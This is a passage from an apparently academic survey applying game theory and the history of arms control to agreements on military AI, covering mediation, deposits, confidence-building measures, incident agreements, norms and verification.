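The same arithmetic should apply when the alternative to an agreement is an arms race, provided that either side can start one, racing is wasteful, and each side knows things about its own ability that its rival doesn't. Military AI fits these conditions well, because outsiders can't easily judge the quality of a targeting program. The more dangerous a race looks to both sides, the easier it is to find a division that even a confident government will accept.

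Fey and Ramsay also examine what changes when states can refuse to negotiate but can't reject the outcome. Each state privately knows the payoff it would get from war, and the two payoffs always add up to less than 1. A third party asks each state for its war payoff. If the two claims add up to less than 1, each state gets what it claimed. If they add up to 1 or more, at least one state has lied, and each state gets its claim minus 1, which is a loss. Each state then does best by telling the truth, and war never happens. The third party can keep everything that peace saves or give it all to a favorite, so it doesn't have to be impartial. No power can impose such a rule on the United States and China, but a great power might impose one on smaller rivals that buy weapons from it.

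### What a mediator can do without force

*Mediation and Peace* (Hörner, Morelli and Squintani, 2015) shows that a mediator who can only make suggestions can prevent as many wars as an arbitrator whose rulings bind. Its model has strong and weak states like the ones above. The mediator meets each state in private, asks whether it is strong, and then either proposes a division or walks away, in which case the two fight. With the numbers from the example, the best plan is as follows.

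| Private reports | What the mediator does |
|---|---|
| Both weak | Proposes an even split |
| One strong, one weak | Proposes 60–40 for the strong state three times in four, and otherwise an even split |
| Both strong | Proposes an even split 37.5 percent of the time, and otherwise walks away |

The walkouts stop weak states from pretending to be strong. The occasional even split between unequal states keeps the strong one from learning that its rival is weak. When a strong state is offered an even split, its rival is equally likely to be strong or weak, so the strong state expects exactly 0.5 from a war and has no reason to refuse. War follows in 10 percent of cases, all of them between two strong states.

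If the two states instead told each other their strength directly, a strong state facing a weak one would always insist on 60. A weak state would then gain more by pretending to be strong. To discourage this, talks would have to break down five times in six when both states claimed to be strong, and war would follow in 13 percent of all cases.

The mediator must therefore keep secrets and walk away from some disputes that one more proposal could settle. Hörner and colleagues acknowledge that mediation may be no better than direct talks if the mediator can't commit to this. Private meetings also bring no advantage in Fey and Ramsay's work, where the hidden information is the cost of war. Mediators are still common in practice. According to figures that Hörner and colleagues cite, they took part in 30 percent of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and in 46 percent of those after 1990.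 For military AI, the mediator would have to learn how good each side's systems are, which armies guard closely.

### Offers that give secrets away

Some of the theory of private information began as advice to arms negotiators. In the mid-1960s the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm, to study the Geneva disarmament talks with the Soviet Union. The team included Robert Aumann and Michael Maschler. In Hart (2006), *An interview with Robert Aumann*, Aumann recalls being struck that the same two parties met again and again, which suggested a repeated game, and that neither knew how many weapons the other had. An American proposal might change what the Soviets believed about the American arsenal, and so change what they did in later rounds. Aumann, Maschler and Richard Stearns set out the theory in reports for the agency between 1966 and 1968.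 According to the publisher's summary of the 1995 book that collects them, the reports deal with gradual disarmament when neither side knows what any given agreement would be worth to it.

In a simple game, state A has a hidden advantage on either its northern or its southern front, with equal odds. Each month A presses on one front and B guards one. A gains 1 if it presses where it has the advantage while B guards the other front. If A always presses where it is strong, B works this out after the first month and A gains nothing more. If A ignores what it knows and chooses at random, B learns nothing, and A gains 1 in a quarter of the months on average. Over a long contest, A can't do better than that.

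In his interview with Sergiu Hart, Aumann says that a player can use secret information in the long run only to the extent that it is willing to reveal it. Suppose a state's targeting software is secretly better than its rival's. The state would gain from a treaty that capped the number of drones but left software alone, but if it pushes hard for that treaty, the rival can guess why. Hart points out that revealing a secret can also be useful when both sides would gain from sharing it, but the side that reveals it has to find a way to be believed.

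### A long future makes bargaining harder

In the models of retaliation, a state that cares more about the future is easier to hold to an agreement. Fearon argues that the same patience can delay the agreement, because states have to bargain over which deal to adopt before they can enforce it.

In his model, two states choose between two deals, and each prefers a different one. Each holds out in the hope that the other will give in, and both pay the costs of having no agreement while they wait. If the states don't settle at once, the average wait in years is

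(x − y) / (r × [1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

Here x and y are one state's yearly payoffs from its preferred and less preferred deals, r is the rate at which both states discount the future, and c₁ and c₂ are their yearly costs of having no agreement. The table uses x = 1 and y = 0.

| Yearly discount rate | Average wait if each state's cost is 5 | Average wait if each state's cost is 1 |
|---|---|---|
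| 10% | 1 year | 5 years |
| 5% | 2 years | 10 years |
| 2% | 5 years | 25 years |

A patient state holds out longer, because it gains more from a better deal that it will enjoy for longer, and loses less by waiting. States also wait longer when the lack of an agreement does them little harm. Weisiger gives this as one reason the great powers have shown little interest in nuclear arms control, because nothing like the Cuban Missile Crisis has convinced today's leaders that failure could be catastrophic.

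Uneven deals also need quicker detection. In Fearon's enforcement condition, suppose states discount the future by 10 percent a year, breaking out brings 2 a year until the other side responds, and a joint race costs each side 1 a year. An agreement that divides a yearly benefit of 1 evenly holds if detection takes up to 6.9 years. If one side gets nine tenths of the benefit, the limit falls to 4.6 years, because the side with the smaller share is more tempted to cheat. A weaker state will accept a worse deal, since it suffers more without one.

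Fearon applies this argument to the early Cold War. American officials in the 1950s complained that they couldn't verify Soviet compliance, but Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected to win by waiting. He wrote in 1955 that the Soviet economy could not keep matching American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up this bargaining power for little in return. Fearon also warns that successful negotiations don't show that cheating is a minor problem. States that expect any agreement to collapse have no reason to bargain seriously, so serious talks tend to take place only where enforcement looks possible. Where it doesn't, his model predicts vague commitments or none.

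The result about patience depends on the assumption that only two deals are possible. Fearon notes that when states can offer compromises of any size, some models predict immediate agreement and others predict the same long waits. He also found no good way to measure how much governments discount the future, so the historical evidence is suggestive at best.

### Deposits

Requiring deposits is one of four kinds of rule that could ease these problems if written into an agreement. In *Providing Public Goods in the Absence of Strong Institutions*, Gerber and Wichardt propose that every party pay a deposit before the agreement begins. If all of them pay, each gets its deposit back only if it does its share. If any party fails to pay, the others get their deposits back and the agreement lapses.

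Suppose the deposit in the drone game is 3. A state that cheats on a complying rival gets 5 − 3, or 2, which is less than the 3 it gets by complying. Paying the deposit is also safe, because if the rival doesn't pay, the state gets its money back and both race as they would have anyway. The penalty no longer depends on the victim's willingness to retaliate, because the violator has already handed over the money.

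If states post deposits that they lose for cheating, someone has to hold the money and decide whether a state has cheated. The deposit has to grow as inspectors miss more violations and as a breakout becomes more valuable, so it would be enormous for a decisive weapon. Few governments would place assets of that size beyond their own control, particularly after Western governments froze Russia's foreign reserves in 2022. A rival that stood to receive the money might also be tempted to make a false accusation. For a modest limit on drones, a neutral bank could hold a deposit large enough to deter cheating.

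### Conditional promises

A state can also make its promise of restraint conditional on restraint by others. This removes the risk of being the only one to hold back, which is the obstacle to cooperation in an assurance game. Suppose five states will each commit only if at least one other does. If they decide one at a time, none will go first, but if an official collects their conditional promises and finds the largest group whose conditions are all met, all five commit together.

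In a prisoner's dilemma, a conditional promise helps only if it is binding, so the agreement again depends on detection and retaliation. The condition must also refer to something each side can see. For example, a promise to remove autonomous strike modes if the other side does the same is much harder to apply than a promise to close a test range on the same terms.

### Minimum participation

Many treaties take effect only when enough states have ratified them. The economist Scott Barrett explored why that matters for environmental treaties, which, like arms control treaties, have no outside enforcer. In *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994), he found that such agreements can achieve little when many countries share the problem.

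A simple version has ten states. Each state that restrains itself loses 5 and gives every state, including itself, a benefit of 2. No state restrains itself alone, since it would get 2 − 5 = −3. Three states that restrain themselves together get 1 each, and none leaves because the other two would then stop restraining themselves. A fourth state would get 3 by joining but gets 6 by staying out. The agreement therefore stops at three members, although each of the ten would get 15 if all took part.

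Now suppose the treaty takes effect only if all ten ratify. Each state gets 15 if all sign and nothing otherwise, so all of them sign. But the states may not keep to the threshold. If one refuses, the other nine would get 13 each by going ahead without it, and the holdout would get 18, so a state that expects the others to go ahead has reason to refuse. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, assumes that states act in their collective interest in this way. He finds that full cooperation is possible only for a "small" number of countries, which can mean fewer than three or as many as 200, depending on the problem. In the example, the number depends on the ratio of cost to benefit. If restraint cost 19 instead of 5, no group smaller than ten would be worth keeping, so all ten would join.

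A treaty that cannot enter into force until particular countries ratify it gives each of them a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty needs ratification by 44 listed states and has not entered into force since it opened for signature in 1996. A military AI treaty could require fewer ratifications if only a few states matter, but each of them would know that it could hold up the rest.

Barrett's results concern who joins an agreement. McEvoy and Stranlund (2006), in *Enforcing ‘Self-Enforcing’ International Environmental Agreements*, observe that theorists have typically used the idea of a self-enforcing agreement to predict how many members it will have. Whether members then comply is a separate question, and the cost of checking compliance can change how many want to join.

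### Review, escape and withdrawal

Military technology changes quickly, and a state may hesitate to sign a limit it could regret in five years. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that states deal with this uncertainty by limiting how long an agreement lasts and planning to renegotiate it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, ran for 25 years before its members decided in 1995 to extend it indefinitely.

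A fixed term also eases the bargaining problem that Fearon describes, because winning the better deal matters less. But a known final year gives each side a reason to cheat unless both expect to renew. Gan's AI pause has a fixed term with the option of an earlier restart. An early review could give a drone agreement similar flexibility, though each review might reopen every dispute over terms.

An escape clause lets a state suspend its obligations for a while without ending the agreement. The main difficulty is again private information, because any state can claim an emergency. Requiring the state to pay its rival can separate real emergencies from false ones. Suppose each state gets 3 a year when both comply. Deploying its drones while its rival holds back normally brings a state 5 for the year, but 15 when it faces a sudden threat from a third country. If it must pay its rival 3 to deploy,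 it will comply in a normal year, because deploying would leave it with only 2. In an emergency it will pay and deploy, which leaves it with 12. The rival gets 0 from being the only one to hold back, plus the payment of 3, so it does as well as when both comply. The clause fails if the emergency lead is large enough to let the state stop paying, or if the rival can't tell a paid suspension from the first step of an attack.

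Withdrawal clauses usually require notice, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months. Notice protects the other parties only if they can prepare a response in that time. A state that plans to leave a drone agreement can write its software and test it in simulation while it still complies, give notice, and install the update on the day the notice expires. A longer notice period doesn't prevent this, but it gives the rival more time to prepare its own update. The notice period should therefore be at least as long as the response window, and for AI both may need to change during the agreement.

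## Models of confidence-building measures and norms

Two states that can't agree on a weapons limit, or on what to give up in return for one, may still agree to tell each other more. They can announce exercises, set up a hotline or publish how they test their weapons. These confidence-building measures limit no weapons, so they do little to stop a state that wants to break out. But they can change the behavior of a state that arms only because it fears its rival will.

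### How information changes a choice

Suppose each state gets a payoff of 4 if both hold back their autonomous drones, 3 if it deploys alone, 2 if both deploy and 0 if it holds back alone. In this assurance game, each state prefers joint restraint to any other outcome, but it has to choose without knowing what its rival will do.

Let p be the probability that a state gives to its rival's restraint. Restraining is then worth 4p on average, and deploying is worth 3p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + p. Restraint is the better choice if

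4p ≥ 2 + p, which reduces to p ≥ 2/3.

A state that puts p, the probability that its rival restrains, at 0.5 expects a payoff of 2 from restraining and 2.5 from deploying, so it deploys. If an exchange of data raises p to 0.7 without changing the payoffs or the weapons, the state expects 2.8 from restraining and 2.7 from deploying, so it restrains.

For any assurance game, the threshold is (R − S)/[(R − S) + (C − T)]. It depends heavily on how much a state would gain by deploying alone.

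| Payoff for deploying alone (T) | Lowest p at which restraint pays |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 |
| 3.5 | 0.80 |
| 3.9 | 0.95 |
| Above 4 | None |

In the last row the game has become a prisoner's dilemma, and a state will deploy even if it is certain of its rival's restraint. Just before that point, reassurance can work in principle, but only if it makes a state almost certain that its rival will hold back. Better defenses make reassurance easier. If air defenses raise S from 0 to 1, the threshold in the original game falls from two thirds to one half.

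A measure's value also depends on the initial level of distrust. Suppose observers attend a rival's exercise, and a rival that is holding back would pass their checks 70 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one that is secretly deploying. A pass raises p from 0.5 to 0.7, but if p starts at 0.25, a pass raises it only to 0.44, and the state still deploys. Both sides also need reassurance. If A becomes certain that B wants restraint but B still doubts A, B will deploy, and A has to deploy as well if it knows this.

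### Statements and costly signals

A government's promise to restrain itself may carry little weight even in an assurance game, as Robert Aumann pointed out in 1990. A state that plans to deploy gets a payoff of 3 if its rival restrains and only 2 if its rival deploys, so it wants its rival to restrain and will promise restraint itself, just as a state that plans to restrain would.

Promises are even weaker if the rival might have different payoffs. Andrew Kydd's *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations* (2005) examines this problem, defining trust as a belief that the other side would rather return cooperation than exploit it. Kydd's remedy is the costly signal, a step that a trustworthy state would take but an untrustworthy one would hesitate to take.

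In a simple version of the game, a gesture can reassure a rival only if an opportunist loses more by making it than a cautious player does. Suppose A can't tell whether B is cautious, with the payoffs above, or an opportunist that gets 5 instead of 3 for deploying alone. A will deploy unless a gesture from B convinces it that B is cautious. A cautious B gets 4 after a successful gesture and 2 without one, so it would give up as much as 2 to make the gesture. An opportunist gets 5 by making the gesture and then deploying, so it would give up as much as 3. If the gesture lowers both types' payoffs by the same amount, both would make it when the loss is less than 2, and only the opportunist would when the loss is between 2 and 3.

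A gesture by state B can reassure state A only if it would hurt an opportunist more than a cautious state. For example, closing the only range where B can test autonomous strikes might lower a cautious state's payoff by 1 and an opportunist's by 4, because the opportunist needs the range. Only a cautious state would then close it, and A could safely respond with restraint.

Much of what states might disclose about military AI fails this test. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre discuss the problem in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security. A fighter pilot can tip a wing to show an adversary the missiles underneath, and the adversary can believe what it sees. Paint, lights or a radio signal could mark a drone as autonomous, but a state could just as easily use a false mark. If observers trusted a mark but misunderstood it, the result could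 be worse than having no mark at all.

Voluntary reports are also hard to interpret when states submit them inconsistently. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Puscas, 2024), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute UNIDIR, describes the forms on which members of the Biological Weapons Convention declare their activities. Most states do not submit them consistently, some because they lack the staff and more because they lack the will. A missing form is therefore weak evidence that a state is hiding something, and an honest error can look like concealment. In Europe, by contrast, 35 states agreed in 1975 to exchange information about major military activities voluntarily, and in 1986 they added measures that others could verify. *The Vienna Document 2011 and Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (Miotto) proposes adapting a later agreement in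 that series to military AI.

### After an accident

Some measures matter most after an incident. Suppose an autonomous drone crosses a border and fires on a patrol. The victim doesn't know whether a commander ordered the attack or the software failed. If it retaliates for an accident, it loses 10 from the resulting escalation. If it fails to answer a deliberate attack, it loses 5. It will retaliate if it thinks the chance of a deliberate attack is above two thirds. In a tense period it might put that chance at 70 percent and retaliate every time. If that estimate is right, three in ten of those retaliations are for accidents.

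Now suppose the two states notify each other of where and when they will operate autonomous systems, and that 80 percent of accidents but only 20 percent of deliberate attacks happen inside the announced zones. The chance that an incident was deliberate falls to 37 percent if it happened inside a zone, and the victim holds its fire. The chance rises to 90 percent if the incident happened outside.

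| | No notification | With notification |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents in which the victim retaliates for an accident | 30% | 6% |
| Incidents in which a deliberate attack goes unanswered | 0% | 14% |
| Victim's average loss per incident | 3.0 | 1.3 |

An attacker could strike under cover of an announced exercise. If half of all attacks happened inside the zones, the victim would still do better with notification, losing 2.35 on average. If 80 percent did, the same share as for accidents, notification would not help the victim tell attacks from accidents.

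A hotline lets a state explain an incident, but a state that had attacked on purpose would also call to say it was an accident. The call is more convincing if, at the same time, the caller does something an attacker would not want to do, such as grounding its other drones. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, notes that it is difficult to show that a software failure was an accident.

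A hotline may also fail if fighting moves too fast. Horowitz and Scharre describe a fear, shared by Chinese and American writers, that autonomous systems could fight faster than people can follow. Even a government that wants to stop can't recall a drone that has no communications link. Leaders need time to talk if they are to use a hotline, so an agreement on notification probably needs a rule that autonomous systems hold back at first.

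### An incidents agreement for autonomous systems

The main proposal for a confidence-building measure on military AI is modeled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union. During the 1960s, American and Soviet ships and aircraft regularly harassed each other, and a collision could have started a crisis. The agreement restricted dangerous maneuvers, required signals and advance notice of hazardous activities, and set up regular consultations between the two navies, but did not limit the size of either fleet.

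The agreement was easier to keep than an arms limit because each navy could see what the other's ships did, a captain who broke the rules risked a collision, and either side could respond in kind. It also didn't require either side to give up any capability or reveal how its weapons worked.

Horowitz and Scharre propose an "international autonomous incidents agreement" for drones and uncrewed ships. It would set rules for how these systems behave when they meet, and might also include information on deployments to disputed areas and a channel for resolving incidents as they happen. Outsiders can see whether a drone keeps its distance from other aircraft without inspecting its software, so the rules would avoid part of the conflict between transparency and security that makes inspections of AI software difficult.

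The best rules would be ones that states hurt themselves by breaking. Horowitz and Scharre compare them to the ban on "no quarter," the killing of enemies who try to surrender. An army that kills surrendering enemies gives the rest a reason to fight to the death. For autonomous systems, each state could declare that its systems will never fire first but will fire back. If every state did this, none would gain by shooting first, though a sensor that mistook a harmless act for an attack could still start an exchange.

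The same report draws a warning from the First World War. Older rules required warships to stop merchant vessels and provide for the safety of their crews. A submarine that surfaced to do this exposed itself to attack, and the rules gave way to unrestricted submarine warfare. A rule that autonomous systems must wait for the other side to fire could come under the same pressure in a war. Horowitz wrote in 2026 that an incidents agreement would work best in peacetime, when rivals might have reason to notify each other about their systems.

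Evidence from earlier agreements supports modest hopes. Horowitz and Scharre (2021) refer to the "perceived success" of the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, but Horowitz (2026) concludes that it reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but incidents continued. Still, in 2020 a Chinese officer, Senior Colonel Zhou Bo, recommended the 1972 agreement as a model for talks that would include military AI.

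### Proposals for other failures

Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Casey Mahoney argue in *The Future of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) that states can't be sure how a new weapon changes the unwritten rules of war until they have fought with it. Dialogue could speed up that learning, but the three expect Cold War confidence-building measures to fail unless states adapt them to current conditions.

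States may also field unreliable systems because they expect their rivals to do the same. This is an assurance game, since each side would prefer that both test properly. Publishing how a military tests its AI could help, as could common standards. But an adversary might learn from this how to build more reliable weapons, and Horowitz and Scharre leave open whether reliable or accident-prone enemy systems are the greater threat.

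States could also promise to keep people in control of nuclear launches and to put no nuclear weapons on uncrewed bombers or submarines. A state that wants human control for its own safety will keep it whatever its rival does, so its promise needs little verification. But a government that fears a strike on its leaders might want a system that retaliates automatically, and giving up that system could make it more tempted to launch first in a crisis.

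In May 2024, Puscas asked delegates from a varied group of states to score possible measures from 1 to 4 on political acceptability and expected impact.

| Measure | Failure it addresses | Acceptability | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a national AI strategy | Doubt about a state's aims | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Share testing practices | Hasty use of unreliable systems | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Regular talks between militaries on scenarios that could escalate | Misread intentions | 3.4 | 3.5 |
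| Joint principles for high-risk uses | Dangerous uses, such as in nuclear systems | 3.2 | 3.6 |
| Code of conduct for autonomous weapons | Clashes that nobody intended | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| New UN expert group on these measures | Lack of a forum | 2.5 | 2.7 |

Acceptability tends to fall as the commitment grows, which fits the difference between cheap and costly signals. The most acceptable measure, a published strategy, is one that even an opportunist could adopt. Talks between militaries did well on both scores, perhaps because they promise no further commitment. But the differences are small, and the scores measure the expectations of a small group of diplomats, not effects on military behavior. Some delegates may have scored a code of conduct lower because they want a binding treaty and fear that a code would replace it.

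Unofficial talks between experts, known as Track II, scored 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. UNIDIR (2026) reports that its staff discussed confidence-building measures for military AI with a center at Tsinghua University in Beijing that takes part in such talks with Americans.

### Norms and the problem of attribution

Unlike a hotline, which links particular states, a norm applies to all states. Under Robert Axelrod's 1986 definition, which suits game theory, a norm exists to the extent that people usually act in a certain way and are often punished when seen acting differently. A norm against autonomous strikes without human approval would then depend on many small penalties, such as canceled purchases, hostile votes and lost cooperation.

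Suppose a state gains 2 by violating a norm, and 40 other states would each impose a penalty of 0.1 in response. The total penalty is 4, so the norm holds if everyone can identify the violator. If outsiders can prove who did it only 40 percent of the time, the average penalty falls to 1.6, which is less than the gain from violating. Weak evidence also reduces the number of states that respond. If proof is available half the time, and only half the states accept it, the average penalty is 1.

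Each unpunished violation then weakens the rule further, because other states see that breaking it brings little penalty and lower their estimate of how many states will keep it. In the assurance game, a state that had put the probability of its rival's restraint at 0.7 might lower it to 0.6, and would then deploy.

States could also punish those that leave it to others to punish violations. In Axelrod's computer simulations, this made norms much more stable. José Manuel Galán and Luis Izquierdo ran the simulations for far longer in 2005 and found that norms could collapse even with this second layer of punishment.

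Violations of norms on military AI are particularly hard to prove. A missile leaves the same crater whether a person or a program chose the target, and a government accused of removing human approval can say that an officer pressed the button. An article in Lawfare notes that lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence, and easier still without agreed rules that let others name and shame a violator. The norm "no strike without a person's approval" is clear, as Schelling thought a limit should be, but violations are almost impossible to observe. A norm that autonomous ships must keep a certain distance from other vessels would be easier to enforce.

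Covert attacks raise the same difficulty. In his chapter of a RAND collection, *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller warns that threats of punishment lose force when a victim can't identify who carried out a cyberattack or sabotage. In the same volume, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose that leading states and companies form a "cartel" to make military AI distinguishable from civilian AI, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Companies might join to keep access to government contracts. If it worked, the cartel would make some violations easier to trace, but a state that wanted to hide a system could leave the watermark off.

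Researchers disagree about how much international disapproval restrains states. CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) concludes that in the heat of war, militaries hold back because they fear enemy reprisal, not condemnation from abroad. Germany, for example, withdrew a saw-backed bayonet in the First World War after reports that British and French troops would torture and kill any soldier found with one. By contrast, in Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink's 1998 model, campaigners persuade some governments to adopt a norm, others follow once roughly a third of states have joined, and eventually officials obey without calculating the penalty for breaking it. A state at this last stage would keep a rule that nobody could police. This may have happened with some older weapons, but it can't be assumed for a weapon that armies have barely begun to use and expect to need.

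### Is the race a matter of trust?

Information and norms can sustain restraint by themselves only if the states are in an assurance game. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that states are in one, at least for superintelligence, because a race could provoke a war, end in loss of control over the system, or give a few people enough power to destroy democracy at home. They conclude that a state that trusted its rival to hold back would have no reason to race.

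Their example gives each state a payoff of 10 if both restrain, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it restrains alone. By the formula above, restraint is the better choice whenever a state thinks its rival has more than a one in nine chance of restraining. They therefore think verification can be far from perfect. They distinguish it from a commitment, which would change the payoffs. Verification only makes a breach visible, which is enough in an assurance game because neither state wants to be the first to break the agreement. Inspections would mainly establish initial trust, which would grow as each side saw the other comply, and little enforcement would be necessary.

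The threshold is low because racing alone is assumed to be worth only 2. If it were worth 9.9, each state would need to be 91 percent sure that its rival would not race, and above 10 no amount of trust would be enough. Critics think a lead would be worth a great deal. One advocate of racing says that the winner takes all and "there is no pause button," an argument quoted and rejected in the post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated program. If the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk, both tend to accelerate. If the risk is greater, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

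The disagreement comes down to two numbers. Let V be the value of a lead to a state that survives the race, d the chance that racing ends in disaster, and X the loss that a disaster would bring. Then

T = (1 − d)V − dX.

Suppose joint restraint is worth 4 to a state, and the lead it would gain by racing alone is worth V = 10. Racing alone carries a probability d of a disaster that wipes out the lead and imposes a further loss X. If X is 0, d must be at least 60 percent for joint restraint to be at least as good as racing alone. If d is 15 percent, X must be at least 30, three times the value of the lead. For a government that puts the risk at 5 percent, X must be at least 110.

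Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, use a 15 percent risk in a fuller model and also let the cost of a disaster exceed the value of winning. They find four possible situations:

- If the perceived cost of a disaster is high enough, both states pause without needing any reassurance.
- If it is somewhat lower, each pauses only if it trusts the other to do the same.
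- In some unequal races the leader prefers to pause, but the state that is behind races in the hope of overtaking it.
- If the perceived cost is low, both race, especially when they are nearly level.

Confidence-building measures help only in the second case. In the third, the state that is behind already believes the leader will pause, and it races partly for that reason. Reassurance would make matters worse, so the leader would need to offer a payment or threaten a penalty instead.

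Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost is rising, citing statements by experts and a poll in which 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Polls measure public fears, which may differ from the risk a defense ministry would accept in exchange for a lead. Two governments may also estimate the risk differently. With V at 10 and X at 0, a government that puts the risk of disaster at 70 percent is in an assurance game, while a rival that puts it at 50 percent is in a prisoner's dilemma. Better information about each other's intentions would then give the first government a reason to arm, because it would learn that its rival intends to.

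Information about the technology could do more, because it can change T. In the RAND collection, James Fearon argues, as Delaney does, that even a state with very advanced AI could not reliably destroy a nuclear rival's ability to strike back. He adds that the state could never test such an attack realistically and that its rival could use decoys and vary its methods. A government persuaded of this would expect to gain less from a lead in AI. Mueller adds that leaders' beliefs about AI affect their decisions whether or not they are true, so a government that wrongly expected its rival to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike might attack before the rival could get it.

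## What the record of past arms control shows

Governments have rarely agreed to limit their weapons. Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* counts about 225 arms control agreements since 1713, only somewhat more than the number of wars between states. That count includes terms that winners imposed on losers, such as the Treaty of Versailles. If Coe and Vaynman are right that inspections often reveal too much, we would expect most agreements to cover weapons that a rival can watch from outside or inspect without learning much else.

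### Which weapons states have limited

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe tested a version of this idea on 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or weapon platforms, from firearms to cyber weapons. They graded each on the two criteria that *The Manhattan Trap* borrowed. The first is how easily an outsider can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how closely inspectors have to look. The second is how widely armies and the economy use the technology, which affects how many other secrets inspectors would see. They split technologies that changed over time into periods, which gave 29 cases. They then used treaties, negotiating records and declassified intelligence reports to find out whether states had reached agreements and what obstacles they had faced.

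| Military use easy to tell from civilian use? | Widely used? | Cases | Examples | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2 | Long-range rockets since 1970, space technology before 1970 | Yes, often without inspections |
| Yes | Yes | 16 | Warships, aircraft, tanks, drones from 1982 to 2006 | Yes, with outside monitoring or restricted inspections |
| No | No | 6 | Nuclear and chemical weapons, rockets before 1970 | Intrusive inspections for nuclear and chemical weapons, none for rockets |
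| No | Yes | 5 | Cyber weapons, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970, biotechnology since 1953 | Only the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspections |

Vaynman and Volpe call the group in the last row the dead zone. By their own grading, 23 of the 29 cases strongly support their theory, one supports it moderately, and five neither support nor contradict it.

Their best evidence compares two sets of talks between the same rivals at the same time. In June 1979 the United States and the Soviet Union signed SALT II, which limited long-range nuclear missiles and bombers, while their talks on anti-satellite weapons were stalling. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted any ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, and the Americans refused but could not find a way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. In 1984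 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections would put secrets at unacceptable risk. Anti-satellite talks failed again in the late 1980s, while the two countries were agreeing on detailed missile inspections. General hostility can't explain why only the missile talks succeeded, though Reagan's plans for missile defenses in space gave Washington another reason to avoid limits there.

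The failure of those talks did not lead to an all-out race. The table of historical cases in CNAS's report on AI and arms control lists anti-satellite weapons as a success, because the two superpowers held back without any agreement. Both had tested such weapons, but neither deployed them in large numbers. States therefore sometimes restrain themselves even in the dead zone, where they fail to write treaties.

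These tidy results call for some caution because the same two researchers devised the categories and sorted the cases. Their table grades chemical technology and modern biotechnology identically, as hard to tell from civilian use, little used in armies, and widely used in industry. Yet they place biotechnology in the dead zone and chemical technology among the cases where inspections can work. This matches what happened, since chemical weapons have a treaty with intrusive inspections and biological weapons do not, but the grades alone don't explain the different placements. The difference matters for AI, which resembles biotechnology more than missiles.

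Drones entered the dead zone within a generation. Early military drones looked unlike anything in civilian use, but cheap commercial models blurred the distinction, and states have since considered limits without agreeing on any. AI is not among the 24 technologies Vaynman and Volpe studied. They excluded technologies that only improve or support other weapons, such as electricity and microprocessors, and much military AI fits that description. They still predict that AI will face the problems of the dead zone, even after its military effects become clear, because the difference between a civilian and a military system may lie deep in its code, and showing that code could expose much else. This prediction extrapolates from their data, but it agrees with the models of inspection.

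### Seven negotiations as tests of the theory

Coe and Vaynman tested their model on negotiations in three arms races that together account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over the past two centuries. The model predicts an agreement without inspections where spies and satellites reveal enough, an agreement with inspections where they don't but inspections are safe, and otherwise no agreement.

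| Negotiation | Could rivals check without inspections? | Were inspections acceptable? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's weapons programs, 1990–2003 | No | No | No lasting deal |
| Large warships, 1922 and 1930 | Yes | Not needed | Treaties without inspections |
| Armies and air forces between the wars | No | No | No deal |
| Freeze on long-range missiles, 1964 | No | No | No deal |
| SALT I, 1972 | Yes | Not needed | Agreement without inspections |
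| Intermediate-range missiles, 1980–83 | No | No | No deal |
| Intermediate-range missiles, 1985–87 | No | Yes | INF Treaty with inspections |

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons programs by 1996, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It nevertheless kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had hidden the weapons programs also guarded Saddam Hussein, and he lived in the presidential palaces that were large enough to hide a weapons program. The United States was backing plots to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents on inspection teams. In recordings that American forces captured after the invasion, Saddam and his officials discussed whether the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Outside monitoring could not replace inspections. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear program before the 1991 Gulf War, and inspectors learned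 of other hidden work only after Saddam's son-in-law defected over a family dispute.

The evidence strongly suggests that fear of exposure drove Iraq's behavior. Coe and Vaynman go further and conclude that, without this conflict between transparency and security, the 2003 war would not have happened. That is hard to know, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and proof that he had disarmed might not have satisfied Washington.

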